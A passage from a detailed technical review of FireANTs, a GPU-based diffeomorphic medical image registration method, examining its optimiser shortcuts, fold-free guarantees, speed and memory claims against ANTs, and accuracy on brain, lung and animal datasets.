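with the semicolon separating its two rows. For a gradient g = (1, −1), the product Jg is (5.87, 8.16), and gᵀJg is 5.87 − 8.16 = −2.29. A step along −g therefore raises the cost at that voxel. The determinant of J is 10, so the warp is perfectly valid there. With g = (1, 1), the same Jacobian gives +13.3 and the step works. The outcome depends on how the gradient happens to lie relative to the stretch.

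For a stretch of s to 1 in a plane, the largest rotation θ that is safe for every gradient follows from tan θ = 2√s / (s − 1):

| Stretch | Rotation below which every gradient works |
|---|---|
| none | 90° |
| 2 to 1 | 71° |
| 3 to 1 | 60° |
| 10 to 1 | 35° |

Few places in a healthy brain should approach these limits once the rigid and affine stages have corrected the tilt of the head. An isolated bad voxel does little harm because the loss depends on the sum over the whole image. Problems are more likely where a large region both turns and stretches, as loops of bowel might between two abdominal scans.

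The January 2025 version of the preprint already described leaving out the Jacobian as faster and equally accurate. In the journal article, *Adaptive Riemannian Optimization for Multi-Scale Diffeomorphic Matching*, the Penn group compared FireANTs with and without the Jacobian on brain MRI from the OASIS collection, lung CT from the National Lung Screening Trial, and pairs of abdominal MRI and CT scans of the same patient. The Dice overlap differed by at most 0.002 and the target registration error by at most 0.021 millimetres. Without the Jacobian, registration converged up to 2.75 times faster.

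The abdominal scans make this a reasonably demanding test, since soft organs move more freely than the brain. The test compares only average final accuracy, so it can't show how often individual steps increased the loss or whether the shortcut reduced accuracy for a few difficult patients. All the article's other experiments use the shortcut. A user who suspects large local rotations can restore the full formula by changing one flag.

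### From coarse images to fine ones

A solver that starts at full resolution can easily get stuck matching a fold of cortex to the wrong neighbouring fold, because any small shift makes the match worse. To avoid this, FireANTs, like ANTs, first shrinks both images so that only large structures remain. It aligns the shrunken images, transfers the resulting warp to a finer grid, and continues from there.

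Each round at a given level goes as follows:

1. Deform the shrunken moving image with the current warp and compute the cost.
2. Let PyTorch calculate the gradient g, and multiply it by Jᵀ if the user has asked for this.
3. Pass the result through Adam, which updates its running averages and returns a rescaled field.
4. Choose a step size and compose the small step with the current warp.

The software also applies the two Gaussian blurs mentioned earlier, one to the gradient and one to the warp. Blurring the gradient makes neighbouring voxels move together and keeps Adam from turning noise in featureless regions into deformation. Blurring the warp limits how irregular the accumulated warp can become. The published pseudocode shows neither blur, so an implementation based on it alone will differ from the software.

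The step size comes from the no-fold theorem, under which id + εv is safe if ε is below 1/L, where L is the steepest slope of v. FireANTs sets ε = η/L, where η is the learning rate that the user chooses. It doesn't have to measure L exactly. Two arrows can differ by at most twice the length of the longest arrow, and two voxels are at least one voxel width δ apart, so

L ≤ 2 max‖v‖ / δ.

With this bound in place of L, the longest displacement in any round is η/2 voxel widths. Jena and colleagues set η to 0.25 in their lung experiments, so each point moved at most an eighth of a voxel width per round, and two neighbouring voxels could move closer by at most a quarter of the distance between them.

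Steps this short would take a long time to cover large distances at full resolution. At the coarse levels each voxel is wider, so an eighth of a voxel is a longer distance. The table shows this for the schedule the group used on EMPIRE10, a public lung CT challenge. Its last column gives the greatest total distance the steps at each level can cover, in full-resolution voxels.

| Shrinking factor | Rounds | Voxels, compared with full resolution | Greatest total of the steps |
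|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 1/216 | 150 |
| 4 | 150 | 1/64 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 | 1/8 | 19 |
| 1 | 25 | all | 3 |

The finest level can thus correct an error of about three voxels but not one of ten, so the coarser levels must already have removed any error that large. If the time per round is proportional to the number of voxels, all 450 rounds take only about as long as 38 rounds at full resolution.

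For the same scans, the group used a grid search to set the width of the gradient blur to 6 voxels and that of the warp blur to 0.4. These values are close to the ones in the ANTs entry to the challenge. Repeated blurs accumulate, so an ideal Gaussian blur of 0.4 voxels, applied in each of the 25 rounds at full resolution, would amount to a single blur of two voxels. The updates counteract this blurring in every round, so the final warp can still contain finer detail where matching the images requires it.

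### Moving the warp to a finer grid

Between levels, the program has to fill in displacements for the new voxels. Image-processing software often uses cubic interpolation for this because it gives smooth results, but a cubic curve can overshoot the values it passes through. Suppose a one-dimensional warp sends four neighbouring voxels to −1, 0, 0.1 and 1.1, which keeps them in order but puts the middle two close together. A common cubic scheme, the Catmull–Rom spline, sends the points a quarter and three quarters of the way across the middle gap to 0.067 and 0.033. This reverses their order, so the finer warp has a fold that the coarse one did not. Linear interpolation sends them to 0.025 and 0.075, which keeps them in order.

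Jena and colleagues show the same effect on a two-dimensional warp with strong shear. Cubic interpolation produced a large area with negative determinants, while linear interpolation produced a blocky-looking result but no negative determinants. FireANTs therefore uses linear interpolation.

FireANTs also transfers Adam's two running averages, so that the optimiser doesn't have to start again at each level. Adam takes the square root of the average of squared gradients, so this average must never be negative. Linear interpolation also has the advantage of keeping it positive, whereas cubic interpolation can make it negative.

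### The inverse and the symmetric version

The finished warp leads from the fixed image to the moving one. If the first year's scan is fixed and a doctor marks a spot on the second year's scan, finding the same spot in the first scan takes the inverse. FireANTs computes it after the registration, as a separate optimisation. It looks for the map ψ that minimises

Σₓ ‖ψ(φ(x)) − x‖² + ‖φ(ψ(x)) − x‖².

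Each term measures how far a point is from its starting position after passing through both maps. The program again works from coarse to fine. The resulting ψ is approximate, so anyone who needs precise positions should check how large the remaining distances are. If φ has a fold, no ψ can make all these distances zero.

The symmetric version depends on this inverse. It optimises two warps, φ_F and φ_M, which lead from a midpoint to the fixed and the moving image. In each round it compares I∘φ_F with I′∘φ_M, so both images change shape. The final map is

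φ = φ_M ∘ φ_F⁻¹.

If a blood vessel forks at position 10 in the fixed image and at 14 in the moving image, the fork might lie at 12 in the midpoint image. The inverse of φ_F takes 10 to 12, and φ_M takes 12 to 14. Swapping the roles of the images should give the same correspondence in reverse, apart from errors in the numerical inverse. Using a midpoint requires storing and updating a second warp.

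*Beyond the LUMIR challenge* (2025), a paper on a brain-registration competition, lists the one-directional and symmetric versions separately, as FireANTsGreedy and FireANTsSyN. Users should state which version they ran, particularly in studies of change over time.

### How far the guarantee against folds goes

The mathematical proof behind FireANTs shows that a sufficiently small smooth step has no folds and that composing such steps creates none. The software also stores each result on a grid, blurs it and transfers it between grids, and the proof doesn't cover those operations. The Penn group goes further than the proof when it describes FireANTs's warps as "numerically perfect" diffeomorphisms and says in one figure caption that they are diffeomorphic by construction.

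Zhao, Zhou and Liao similarly point out in *Certified folding-free deformable image registration* (2026) that the FireANTs argument concerns a single continuous step, and that the Penn team checks the finished warp only voxel by voxel. They are promoting a competing method, but their examples are easy to verify.

Blurring can create a fold in two or more dimensions. It replaces each Jacobian with an average of those nearby, and an average of two valid Jacobians may be invalid. Consider two strong shears in different directions:

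A = [ 1 3 ; 0 1 ] and B = [ 1 0 ; 3 1 ].

Both have a determinant of 1, but their average, [ 1 1.5 ; 1.5 1 ], has a determinant of 1 − 2.25 = −1.25. Shears this strong would have to occur within the width of the blur, which is unlikely in most tissue, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. The problem can't arise in one dimension, because an average of positive slopes is positive.

Jena and colleagues say that linear interpolation guarantees a fold-free result when the coarse warp has no folds. They demonstrate this in two dimensions, where the claim holds up well because the warp's Jacobian determinant varies linearly within each grid cell. If it is positive at the four corners, it is positive everywhere in the cell. In three dimensions the determinant is quadratic in each coordinate, so it can be negative between the corners even when it is positive at all of them.

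Zhao and colleagues construct such a cell. With coordinates running from 0 to 1, its determinant is

(1 − 20x/11)(1 − 4x/3).

This equals 1 at x = 0, about 0.03 at x = 0.5 and about 0.27 at x = 1, so a check at the corners and midpoints finds no fold, even though the value is negative between x = 0.55 and x = 0.75. When a program goes from a shrinking factor of 6 to one of 4, some of the new voxels will fall in that range of the old cells, so the stored warp could contain a fold that the check missed.

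The usual check can also miss folds because it uses central differences, which estimate the slope at each point from the points on either side and ignore the point itself. Suppose four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 land at 0, 2.5, 2 and 3. The point that started at 1 has overtaken its neighbour, so the slope between them is −0.5. But the central differences at those two points are (2 − 0)/2 = 1 and (3 − 2.5)/2 = 0.25, which are both positive. Zhao and colleagues found that the public evaluation code of Learn2Reg, a series of registration challenges, reports zero folds for any warp because it raises every determinant to a positive value before counting.

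Zhao and colleagues' own test examines the whole interior of each grid cell and allows for rounding errors. They applied it to warps from nine established methods. Every warp from ANTs' SyN algorithm and from uniGradICON had folded cells that the voxel check had missed, with a median of ten per warp for SyN. A one-millimetre brain scan has about seven million cells, so ten folded ones would barely affect a measurement of hippocampal volume, but the inverse would still fail at those places. In their summary, Zhao and colleagues do not name FireANTs among the methods that folded on every warp.

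The evidence from Penn is favourable within the limits of the voxel check. The lung challenge found no folds in FireANTs' results. In an experiment on OASIS brain scans, described in his thesis, Jena fed the same learned image features to two solvers. Unconstrained gradient descent folded about one per cent of the warp, while FireANTs folded none of it but had a slightly lower Dice overlap. Composing small steps appears to be very effective at preventing folds, but a laboratory that needs a strictly invertible map should test the one it gets.

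### How much of the gain comes from Adam

FireANTs differs from ANTs in its optimiser, its code and usually the hardware it runs on. The Penn group's central argument is that the optimiser matters because registration is ill-conditioned. A direct test would be to run FireANTs on the same images with Adam and with plain gradient descent, tune the step size for each, and compare how long they take to reach the same accuracy. This should be easy to set up because FireANTs lets users swap optimisers.

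Neither the preprint nor the journal article directly compares Adam with plain gradient descent on images. Their only direct comparison uses the valley with two coordinates, which shows that Adam can cope with ill-conditioning. The comparison of warps with velocity fields on 40 brains used Adam for both.

The closest thing to a test on real images is a comparison with ANTs on ordinary processors, where FireANTs doesn't have the advantage of a graphics processor. With both programs using 32 threads and the same coarse-to-fine settings, FireANTs was up to seven times faster. The group credits this to "faster convergence and better implementation" but doesn't say how much each contributed. If the identical settings included the number of rounds, faster convergence could save time only when FireANTs stopped early, and most of the difference would come from the code. The article doesn't say how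 often FireANTs stopped early.

The January 2025 preprint gave a longer list of reasons for the speed-up over ANTs: better settings, faster convergence and more efficient use of the graphics processor. It also attributed the higher accuracy on brain scans to Adam's correction for uneven curvature, which it said led to better solutions. That explanation is plausible, but the group did not test it separately, and the journal article's discussion section omits it.

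In his thesis, Jena rewrote several of the operations that take up most of the time and memory in a registration. This made FireANTs substantially faster without changing the optimiser or the accuracy. His experiment with learned features is less useful for judging Adam, because he compared plain gradient descent with FireANTs but removed the constraint on the warp at the same time. He had also trained the features with plain gradient descent.

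## How much time and memory FireANTs needs

ANTs took an average of 2 hours and 53 minutes to align two brain scans from IBSR18, a public collection of 18 labelled brains, on one thread of a server processor. FireANTs took about six seconds on a graphics processor. Jena and colleagues reported these times in the first preprint, with similar ones for three more collections. A thread is a separate stream of instructions, and a large processor can run dozens at once. *Adaptive Riemannian Optimization for Multi-Scale Diffeomorphic Matching*, the journal article, adds a fifth collection, OASIS, and gives times for ANTs on 32 threads.

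| Collection | ANTs, one thread (2024) | ANTs, 32 threads (2026) | FireANTs, graphics processor (2024) | Average speed-up (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBSR18 | 10,381 s | 324 s | 6.1 s | 1,701 |
| CUMC12 | 15,497 s | 484 s | 6.3 s | 2,475 |
| MGH10 | 10,559 s | 330 s | 4.3 s | 2,487 |
| LPBA40 | 7,274 s | 227 s | 7.0 s | 1,036 |

On all four collections, the 32-thread time for ANTs is the single-thread time divided by 32. Programs rarely speed up in exact proportion to the number of threads, because threads share memory and wait for one another, so the group probably calculated the 32-thread times instead of measuring them. Its estimate that ANTs would need 3.6 years to try 640 combinations of settings on LPBA40 can also be reproduced only if eight threads are exactly eight times as fast as one.

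If so, ANTs would take longer than 324 seconds to align a single pair of scans. The figure is more realistic for a large study, where a laboratory can run 32 single-thread registrations at once and finish one pair every 324 seconds on average, if the machine has enough memory.

The two programs may also have used different settings. The article says the settings were the same, but in the first preprint the group ran ANTs in its recommended configuration and credited part of the speed-up to FireANTs' better settings. If the 2026 times for ANTs come from those earlier runs, some of FireANTs' advantage on ordinary processors may be due to its settings rather than its algorithm.

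### The one-directional and the symmetric version

The article gives separate times for the two versions of FireANTs. These are the averages for IBSR18:

| Program | Processor, 32 threads | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| ANTs (SyN) | 324 s | – |
| FireANTs, one-directional | 120 s | 1.06 s |
| FireANTs, symmetric | 400 s | 2.04 s |

The symmetric version of FireANTs is the closer match to SyN, the ANTs algorithm in this test, because SyN is also symmetric. Computing a second warp makes this version slower, but on a graphics processor it was still 159 times as fast as ANTs. On an ordinary processor, it was slower than ANTs on IBSR18 and one of the other four collections, although ANTs might not be faster if someone actually timed it on 32 threads.

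According to the abstract, FireANTs "more than doubles the speed" of ANTs on an ordinary processor. On IBSR18, this was true of the one-directional version, which was 2.7 times as fast as ANTs, but not of the symmetric version. A laboratory without a graphics processor that needs symmetric registration may therefore gain no speed by switching from ANTs.

### Hardware, code and algorithm

Nearly all of FireANTs' speed-up over ANTs on the IBSR18 collection comes from moving to a graphics processor. Roughly, one-directional FireANTs is 2.7 times as fast as ANTs on the same processor, and moving it to a graphics processor speeds it up by another factor of 113, for a total of about 306. For the symmetric version, the factors are 0.81 (slower than ANTs) and 196.

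The algorithm may still matter. ANTs is written in C++ for ordinary processors, while FireANTs relies on PyTorch, whose developers have put much of their effort into graphics processors. FireANTs could therefore run slowly on an ordinary processor even if its algorithm needs fewer rounds.

The Penn group later rewrote the slowest operations without changing the algorithm, which makes the code's contribution easier to isolate. *A Scalable Distributed Framework for Multimodal GigaVoxel Image Registration* (Jena, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports that symmetric FireANTs took 2.55 seconds and 1,616 megabytes of memory per OASIS pair. The rewritten version was 2.65 times as fast, taking a little under a second, and used 41.5 per cent less memory.

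They achieved this by fusing operations. A graphics processor has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one next to its computing units. Ordinary PyTorch code calculates local cross-correlation, for example, in separate steps, and writes an image-sized intermediate result to main memory after each one. A fused routine does several steps while the numbers are still in fast memory. This saves time as well as memory, because these operations spend more time moving numbers than calculating with them.

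The group measured the effect of only one algorithmic change on its own, a factor of up to 2.75 from leaving out the Jacobian. It did not test Adam's contribution separately.

### Other solvers and other timings of ANTs

The article doesn't time FireANTs against other fast solvers, such as Greedy, CLAIRE or the graphics-processor version of NiftyReg. Mang reports that CLAIRE solves for 50 million unknowns in less than five seconds, or more than 10 million per second. Symmetric FireANTs took 2.04 seconds on IBSR18, where a warp has about 25 million unknowns, or roughly 12 million per second. The images, graphics processors and stopping rules all differed, so one can only say that the two programs' speeds are in the same range. A laboratory that already uses a solver on a graphics processor is unlikely to get results hundreds of times faster by switching to FireANTs.

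Zhao and colleagues instead ran FireANTs, ANTs and NiftyReg with the same time limit of 90 seconds per image pair. A fixed limit is useful because any iterative solver can be made to look fast by stopping it early. It leaves only the quality of the results to compare.

Reported run times for ANTs vary widely. In *Cycle Inverse-Consistent TransMorph* (2026), a paper on a new network for brain MRI, ANTs averaged 55 seconds per pair on 15 virtual processors. Even if all 15 were busy throughout, that amounts to less than 14 minutes on a single thread, compared with nearly three hours in the first FireANTs preprint. *Benchmarking Intra-Patient 3D Deformable Multimodal Image Registration* (2026) reports 8.78 seconds for SyN on scans from the Human Connectome Project.

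Image size and hardware explain some of this spread, and settings probably explain much of the rest. ANTs lets the user choose the number of rounds, the finest resolution and the measure of mismatch. One such measure, local cross-correlation, takes far longer to compute than another, mutual information. A FireANTs run of two seconds would be a modest improvement on an ANTs run of 8.78 seconds. Anyone deciding whether to switch should time both programs on their own scans with their usual settings.

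### Lung scans

The lung scans in the EMPIRE10 challenge have up to 70 million voxels and are much larger than the brain scans. The Penn group compared FireANTs' running times with those of two earlier methods on the 30 pairs of lung scans.

| | ANTs | DARTEL | FireANTs | Speed-up over ANTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 h 14 min | 7 h 16 min | 39 s | 563 |
| Smallest value | 55 min | 1 h 8 min | 9 s | 321 |
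| Largest value | 12 h 41 min | 10 h 11 min | 1 min 5 s | 1,231 |

The group didn't run ANTs or DARTEL for this table. It took their times from the description that accompanied an old entry to the challenge, which doesn't give the hardware or the number of threads, so the times can't be reproduced, as the journal article acknowledges. Both would presumably run faster on a modern processor, but nobody can say by how much. The time of 39 seconds for registering a large pair of lung scans is more reliable, because the group measured it on a known graphics processor, an Nvidia A6000.

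### How the headline claim changed

The abstract of the first preprint gives a speed-up of 300 to 2,000 times. Elsewhere the paper gives a figure of up to 3,200, and the largest ratio in its tables for a single pair of images is 3,774. All the ratios above 2,000 come from brain scans that ANTs processed with only one thread.

By the March 2026 version, the abstract claimed speedups of about 2.5 times on an ordinary processor and up to 1,200 times on a graphics processor. The second figure matches the largest ratio in the lung table, 1,231, so it depends on one pair of scans and on unknown hardware. The published abstract makes a more cautious claim of "two orders of magnitude", or roughly a hundredfold, but the article's introduction and discussion still claim up to three orders of magnitude.

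On IBSR18, the average speed-up over ANTs fell from about 1,700 times in 2024 to 306 times for the one-directional version in 2026. Counting 32 threads for ANTs instead of one would have reduced the ratio by a factor of 32, but it fell by less because the time for FireANTs also dropped, from 6.11 seconds to 1.06.

On the day of publication, Penn Engineering said FireANTs runs "hundreds to thousands times faster" than ANTs, depending on the problem. The article's results for brains and its averages for lungs support a speedup in the hundreds, but a speedup in the thousands is supported only by the single-thread comparison from 2024 or a generous reading of the result for the one lung pair. For a user with a modern processor and a graphics card, a better estimate is 100 to 400 times faster than a slow, thorough ANTs run.

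### Building a template

Speed matters most when a program repeats registration many times. To build a template, the software starts with a rough average of all the subjects' images, registers every subject to it, averages the aligned images into a sharper template, and repeats the process with the new template. Six rounds with 16 subjects require 96 registrations.

In their largest test, Jena and his co-authors built a mouse-brain template with voxels 25 micrometres wide, using images from a collection of 55 brains. They followed a published ANTs recipe with six rounds of refinement. With the same configuration and number of iterations, ANTs took 141.5 hours on a machine with 64 threads, and FireANTs took 22 minutes on eight graphics processors. FireANTs was 386 times as fast, but eight graphics processors are a lot of equipment. If the work divides evenly among them, a single one would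 take about three hours, which is 48 times as fast as ANTs.

Nobody had outlined the structures in the mouse brains, so the group could only compare the two templates by eye. The group judged them similar overall but found the FireANTs template crisper around the fluid-filled chambers and in the cerebellum.

In a smaller test with 16 human brains from OASIS, ANTs took 2 hours and 16 minutes to build a template and FireANTs took 32 seconds, which is 255 times faster. The group then registered the brains to each template and measured how well their labelled structures overlapped. The average Dice score was 0.704 with the ANTs template and 0.722 with the FireANTs template. This small gain, on 16 brains from one collection, is weak evidence that the FireANTs template is better, but it suggests that the shorter running time did not reduce accuracy.

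### The week that became minutes

Penn Engineering's announcement also says that FireANTs can in some cases do "in minutes what would have taken prior techniques an entire week", but does not name the cases. The claim most likely comes from a passage in the journal article about NextBrain, a tool from other researchers that labels the structures in a brain scan and uses FireANTs for one step. According to the article, processing a scan of a brain outside the body, at a resolution of 300 micrometres, used to take a week on a workstation with many processor cores and now takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor. Processing an ordinary scan of a living person used to take two to three days.

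These times are for NextBrain's whole analysis, which labels every voxel as well as registering the scan. The article credits the improvement to "GPU-based toolkits including FireANTs", so FireANTs accounts for only part of it. The mouse template is another possible source of the "1 week" figure, since 141.5 hours is almost six days, but the article uses those words only for NextBrain. ANTs did not take a week to register one pair of scans in either case.

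### Speed compared with trained networks

The Penn group found that FireANTs was faster than most of the trained networks it tested, even though a network computes a warp in a single pass and FireANTs needs hundreds of rounds. Each round takes little computation per voxel, while a network's pass may include dozens of layers that each process many image-sized arrays.

Small networks can still be much faster than FireANTs, which needs one or two seconds for a brain pair. In *Benchmarking Intra-Patient 3D Deformable Multimodal Image Registration*, which didn't include FireANTs, VoxelMorph took 0.028 seconds per pair and multiGradICON, a larger general-purpose network, took 0.179 seconds.

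FireANTs closes part of this gap by aligning several pairs at once. Batching helps because a single brain pair doesn't fully occupy a large graphics processor, and because starting each operation adds a fixed delay. In batches of 32 OASIS pairs, FireANTs needed an average of less than 0.25 seconds per pair, so a whole batch may take up to eight seconds. This helps a laboratory with thousands of scans but not a doctor with one patient.

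The group timed only the registration call, leaving out reading and preparing the images, loading the network and processing the output. It argues that including these steps would favour FireANTs even more. That is plausible for a single pair, since a network has to load its weights first. In a long series, the program loads the weights only once, so the loading time per pair becomes negligible.

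These extra steps can easily take longer than the registration. *Cycle Inverse-Consistent TransMorph* reported an average of 6.89 seconds for VoxelMorph, almost 250 times the figure in the other benchmark. The network alone should not take that long on a modern graphics processor, so the time presumably includes some loading and saving. If reading two scans and writing a warp takes several seconds, a user will barely notice whether the registration took 0.03 seconds or 2 seconds.

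### Why networks need more memory

FireANTs has a clearer advantage in memory. When the Penn group enlarged a pair of OASIS scans step by step, FireANTs needed as little as a tenth of the memory the networks used. On ordinary OASIS scans, it also fitted more than twice as many pairs into one batch as any of the networks.

Adding up what FireANTs has to store gives an estimate of the memory it needs. An OASIS scan of 160 by 192 by 224 voxels has 6.9 million voxels. At four bytes per number, one image takes 28 megabytes and one warp, with three numbers per voxel, takes 83. The gradient takes another 83, and Adam's two running averages take 165 together. Including both images, the one-directional version needs about 390 megabytes. The symmetric version has two warps, each with its own gradient and averages, and needs about 720 megabytes.

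The measured 1,616 megabytes also include intermediate results. In a standard PyTorch implementation, local cross-correlation can add 16 image-sized arrays, and another 16 when the program computes the gradient. Together they would take up to 880 megabytes, enough to explain the difference. The fused version keeps only five such arrays. Mutual information can need far more memory, because standard code stores a value for every combination of voxel and brightness bin. Jena and colleagues estimate that with 32 bins, this takes 7.5 gigabytes for a typical clinical scan, and their fused version avoids up to 98 per cent of it.

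A network has to store its feature maps, which are arrays that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. A layer with 16 feature maps at full resolution produces 16 numbers per voxel, or 440 megabytes for the same OASIS scan, which is more than the whole estimate for one-directional FireANTs. Most registration networks also pass the output of their early layers directly to the late ones to preserve fine detail, so the program must keep those large arrays in memory until the end.

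In independent tests, networks also needed a lot of memory. Those in the intra-patient benchmark used between 7.6 and 24.6 gigabytes, while the classical methods ran without a graphics processor. When Zhao and colleagues tried to run SynthMorph on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, it ran out of memory. Many research groups have cards of that size or smaller.

The difference matters more at higher resolution. Halving the width of the voxels multiplies their number by eight, and the memory for feature maps grows in proportion. For a pair of brain images with voxels 0.25 millimetres wide, the Penn group found that the first layer of a standard network alone produced 27 gigabytes of output. The group extrapolated that existing networks would need up to 1.2 terabytes to process such a pair whole, compared with less than 45 gigabytes for a solver. A network can process the image in patches instead,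 but it may then miss a displacement that carries tissue from one patch to another.

### Very large images

FireANTs registered a pair of mouse-cortex microscope images, each with 340 million voxels, in two to three minutes on a single A6000 GPU. The warp for an image of this size takes about four gigabytes, which fits easily in the GPU's memory.

Some images are too large for any single graphics processor. The Penn group's largest example is a human brain scanned after death at a resolution of 0.1 millimetres. Its warp has 11.8 billion numbers and takes up about 47 gigabytes. That is nearly all the memory of an A6000 graphics processor, and the program also has to store images and gradients.

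For such cases, Jena, Zope and their colleagues divide the images and the warp among several graphics processors. Each processor holds a block of the volume plus a thin border from the neighbouring blocks, which it needs for blurring and for computing cross-correlation over small windows. Reading brightness from the moving image is harder, because a displaced point can land in another processor's block. The processors solve this by passing their pieces of the moving image around in a ring. Each one adds the contributions it can compute from the piece it has, and after a full circuit every point has its brightness value. Eight A6000s registered the 0.1-millimetre brain this way in about a minute. The group also reports that the system needs about a fifth as much memory as CLAIRE, which can also spread a registration over several processors.

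Adam's memory use becomes a problem at this scale because its two averages take twice as much memory as the warp. *Factored Levenberg–Marquardt for Diffeomorphic Image Registration* (Jena, Chaudhari and Gee, 2026) proposes a different optimiser for FireANTs that reduces memory use by up to 24.6 per cent on large volumes. The new optimiser matched or beat Adam's accuracy on three of four benchmarks, with settings tuned only on brain MRI.

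## Accuracy on public images with known labels

*Adaptive Riemannian Optimization for Multi-Scale Diffeomorphic Matching* reports tests of FireANTs on more than 15,000 pairs of images from fourteen datasets. The images come from people, macaques, sheep, mice, rats and zebrafish, but most of the pairs come from PRIME-DE, an open collection of primate brain scans. The Penn group used its scans of 116 macaques and aligned each scan with the other 115, which makes 13,340 pairs. Five collections of ordinary human brain scans add about 2,500 pairs, and two lung collections add 40.

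Pairs that share an animal are not independent tests. Each macaque appears in 230 pairs, 115 times as the fixed image and 115 times as the moving one, so one bad scan can lower 230 scores. The number of animals or people is a better guide to how much evidence there is than the number of pairs.

The group compared FireANTs with other programs on ten of the datasets and scored the results itself. Of the other four, it used the abdominal scans only to test the shortcut that leaves out the Jacobian, and the mouse brain images used to build the large template have no labels. The last two, the EMPIRE10 lung scans and the RnR-ExM microscope images, belong to challenges whose organisers keep the answers private.

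### Brains with hand-drawn labels

In 2009 Arno Klein and colleagues compared 14 registration programs on brain images of 80 healthy people, and ANTs ranked among the best. The images came from four collections that have been a standard test ever since. People labelled the brain regions by hand, using a different scheme for each collection.

| Collection | Brains | Labelled regions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
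| IBSR18 | 18 | 84 | 306 |
| CUMC12 | 12 | 128 | 132 |
| MGH10 | 10 | 74 | 90 |
| LPBA40 | 40 | 56 | 1,560 |

Jena and colleagues ran FireANTs on all 2,088 pairs, along with ANTs, VoxelMorph, SynthMorph and Symmetric Log Demons, an older iterative solver. FireANTs had the highest overlap on all four collections. The group presents the scores as box plots, which make the exact size of the lead hard to read. The lead was clear on IBSR18 and CUMC12, where FireANTs' median target overlap was above the third quartile for ANTs, meaning that half of the FireANTs alignments beat a score that only a quarter of the ANTs alignments reached. The group makes no such claim for MGH10 and LPBA40, where the lead was presumably smaller relative to the spread.

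The group also sampled 15 regions from each collection, and FireANTs again had higher median overlaps than ANTs. This gives some reassurance that a few large structures did not produce the result.

The group also stresses that FireANTs improved on every measure of volume overlap, but these measures are largely redundant. The false-negative rate, the share of a region in the fixed image that the warped region fails to cover, is one minus the target overlap. Another measure, volume similarity, compares only the sizes of the two regions, so equally large regions in different places get a perfect score.

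The group used the two networks with the weights their developers had published. For VoxelMorph, the group first resampled the scans to one-millimetre cubic voxels, because the network was noticeably less accurate on the original, elongated voxels. The three solvers ran on the original scans.

### OASIS, where FireANTs did not win

The version of OASIS that the Learn2Reg challenges distribute has 414 brain scans, with 35 structures labeled by software. Besides Dice overlap, the group measured the 95th percentile of the distances between a structure's boundaries in the two images. A few badly placed stretches of boundary can raise this distance while hardly changing the Dice score.

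| Method | Dice overlap | Surface distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Affine stage only | 0.572 | 3.83 |
| VoxelMorph | 0.753 | – |
| SynthMorph | 0.785 | 2.31 |
| ANTs | 0.786 | 2.21 |
| FireANTs | 0.791 | 2.79 |
| Log Demons | 0.804 | 2.07 |

FireANTs scored 0.005 higher than ANTs in Dice overlap, a very small difference compared with the standard deviation of about 0.03, and slightly lower than Log Demons. Its surface distance was the largest among the four deformable methods that have that measurement. Jena and colleagues describe all the methods as on a par, "with no significant differences". That description is fair for most of the Dice scores but generous for the surface distances.

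Log Demons, which optimises a stationary velocity field, ranks first here, and DARTEL does well on LPBA40. Both results suggest that the way a deformation is represented matters little for brains that start out well aligned.

The VoxelMorph figure may come from a separate evaluation, because its standard deviation is 0.145, about five times that of the other deformable methods, and it has no surface distance. The number of image pairs is also unclear. The group writes that it registered all 414 pairs, but 414 is the number of scans, and the table's caption refers to the validation set, which is only part of the collection.

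*Deep Implicit Optimization enables Robust Learnable Features for Deformable Image Registration* (2024), by the same three researchers, reports the same scores for FireANTs, ANTs, Log Demons and SynthMorph. It adds two more iterative methods, NiftyReg at 0.775 and ConvexAdam at 0.792. Five solvers with quite different optimisers scored within 0.03 of one another using only image brightness. The paper's own system scored 0.862. It passes the images through a network trained with labels, then aligns the resulting features with an iterative solver.

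This suggests that on OASIS the information in the images limits accuracy more than the optimiser does. If so, an optimiser that converges faster will save time but won't improve the alignment much. Part of the increase to 0.862 may also come from the network learning where the labelling software tends to draw boundaries, which is not quite the same as finding matching tissue.

### Lungs breathing in and out

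The NLST scans come from the National Lung Screening Trial, and each pair shows one patient's lungs after an inhale and after an exhale. Learn2Reg's version has 200 pairs for training and 10 for validation, and the group reports results on the validation pairs. Each pair has more than a thousand matching keypoints, located by software that detects distinctive spots, so the score is a distance in millimetres instead of an overlap.

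The score, TRE30, is the 70th percentile of the target registration error. FireANTs scored 1.18 millimetres, meaning that 70 per cent of the keypoints ended up within that distance of their partners. The score would be the same whether the other 30 per cent were slightly or very far off.

| Method | TRE30 (mm) | Reduction with FireANTs |
|---|---|---|
| FireANTs | 1.18 | – |
| uniGradICON, refined on each pair | 1.77 | 33% |
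| uniGradICON, single pass | 2.07 | 43% |
| ANTs | 3.04 | 61% |

The article claims a 50.8 per cent improvement over uniGradICON, but neither version's results support that figure. For FireANTs' error of 1.18 millimetres to be that much lower, uniGradICON's would have to be 2.40 millimetres. The most likely explanation is that the group divided by the wrong number. The refined network's error is 0.59 millimetres larger than FireANTs', which is 50 per cent of FireANTs' error, and rounding could explain the remaining 0.8. The reduction should be calculated as a share of the refined network's larger error, which gives 33 per cent.

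FireANTs' error was a third lower than the refined foundation model's, which is still a strong result, though it comes from only ten patients. The gap between FireANTs and ANTs is harder to interpret, because some of ANTs' 3.04 millimetre error may come from settings that did not suit these scans. ANTs was among the best methods in the EMPIRE10 lung challenge, where its own developers chose the settings.

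### From 9.4-tesla brains to zebrafish

The remaining tests use images unlike those on which most registration networks train. In these tests, the group also included Vector Field Attention (VFA), a network with a built-in search for matching positions. Its developers claim that it generalises because of this search.

| Images | Amount | Score | Reduced resolution for the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
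| UltraCortex, human brains at 9.4 tesla | 12 labelled brains | Dice overlap of grey and white matter | 1 mm instead of 0.6–0.8 mm |
| PRIME-DE, macaque brains | 116 animals | Dice overlap of tissue types | – |
| Rat brain to mouse brain | one pair of atlases | Mutual information of the labels | 50 µm instead of 25 µm |
| Larval to adult zebrafish brain | one pair of atlases | Mutual information of the images | – |

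FireANTs came first in all four. SynthMorph, uniGradICON and VFA roughly matched ANTs on the human and macaque brains but did much worse on the rodents and fish. VFA also did poorly on LPBA40.

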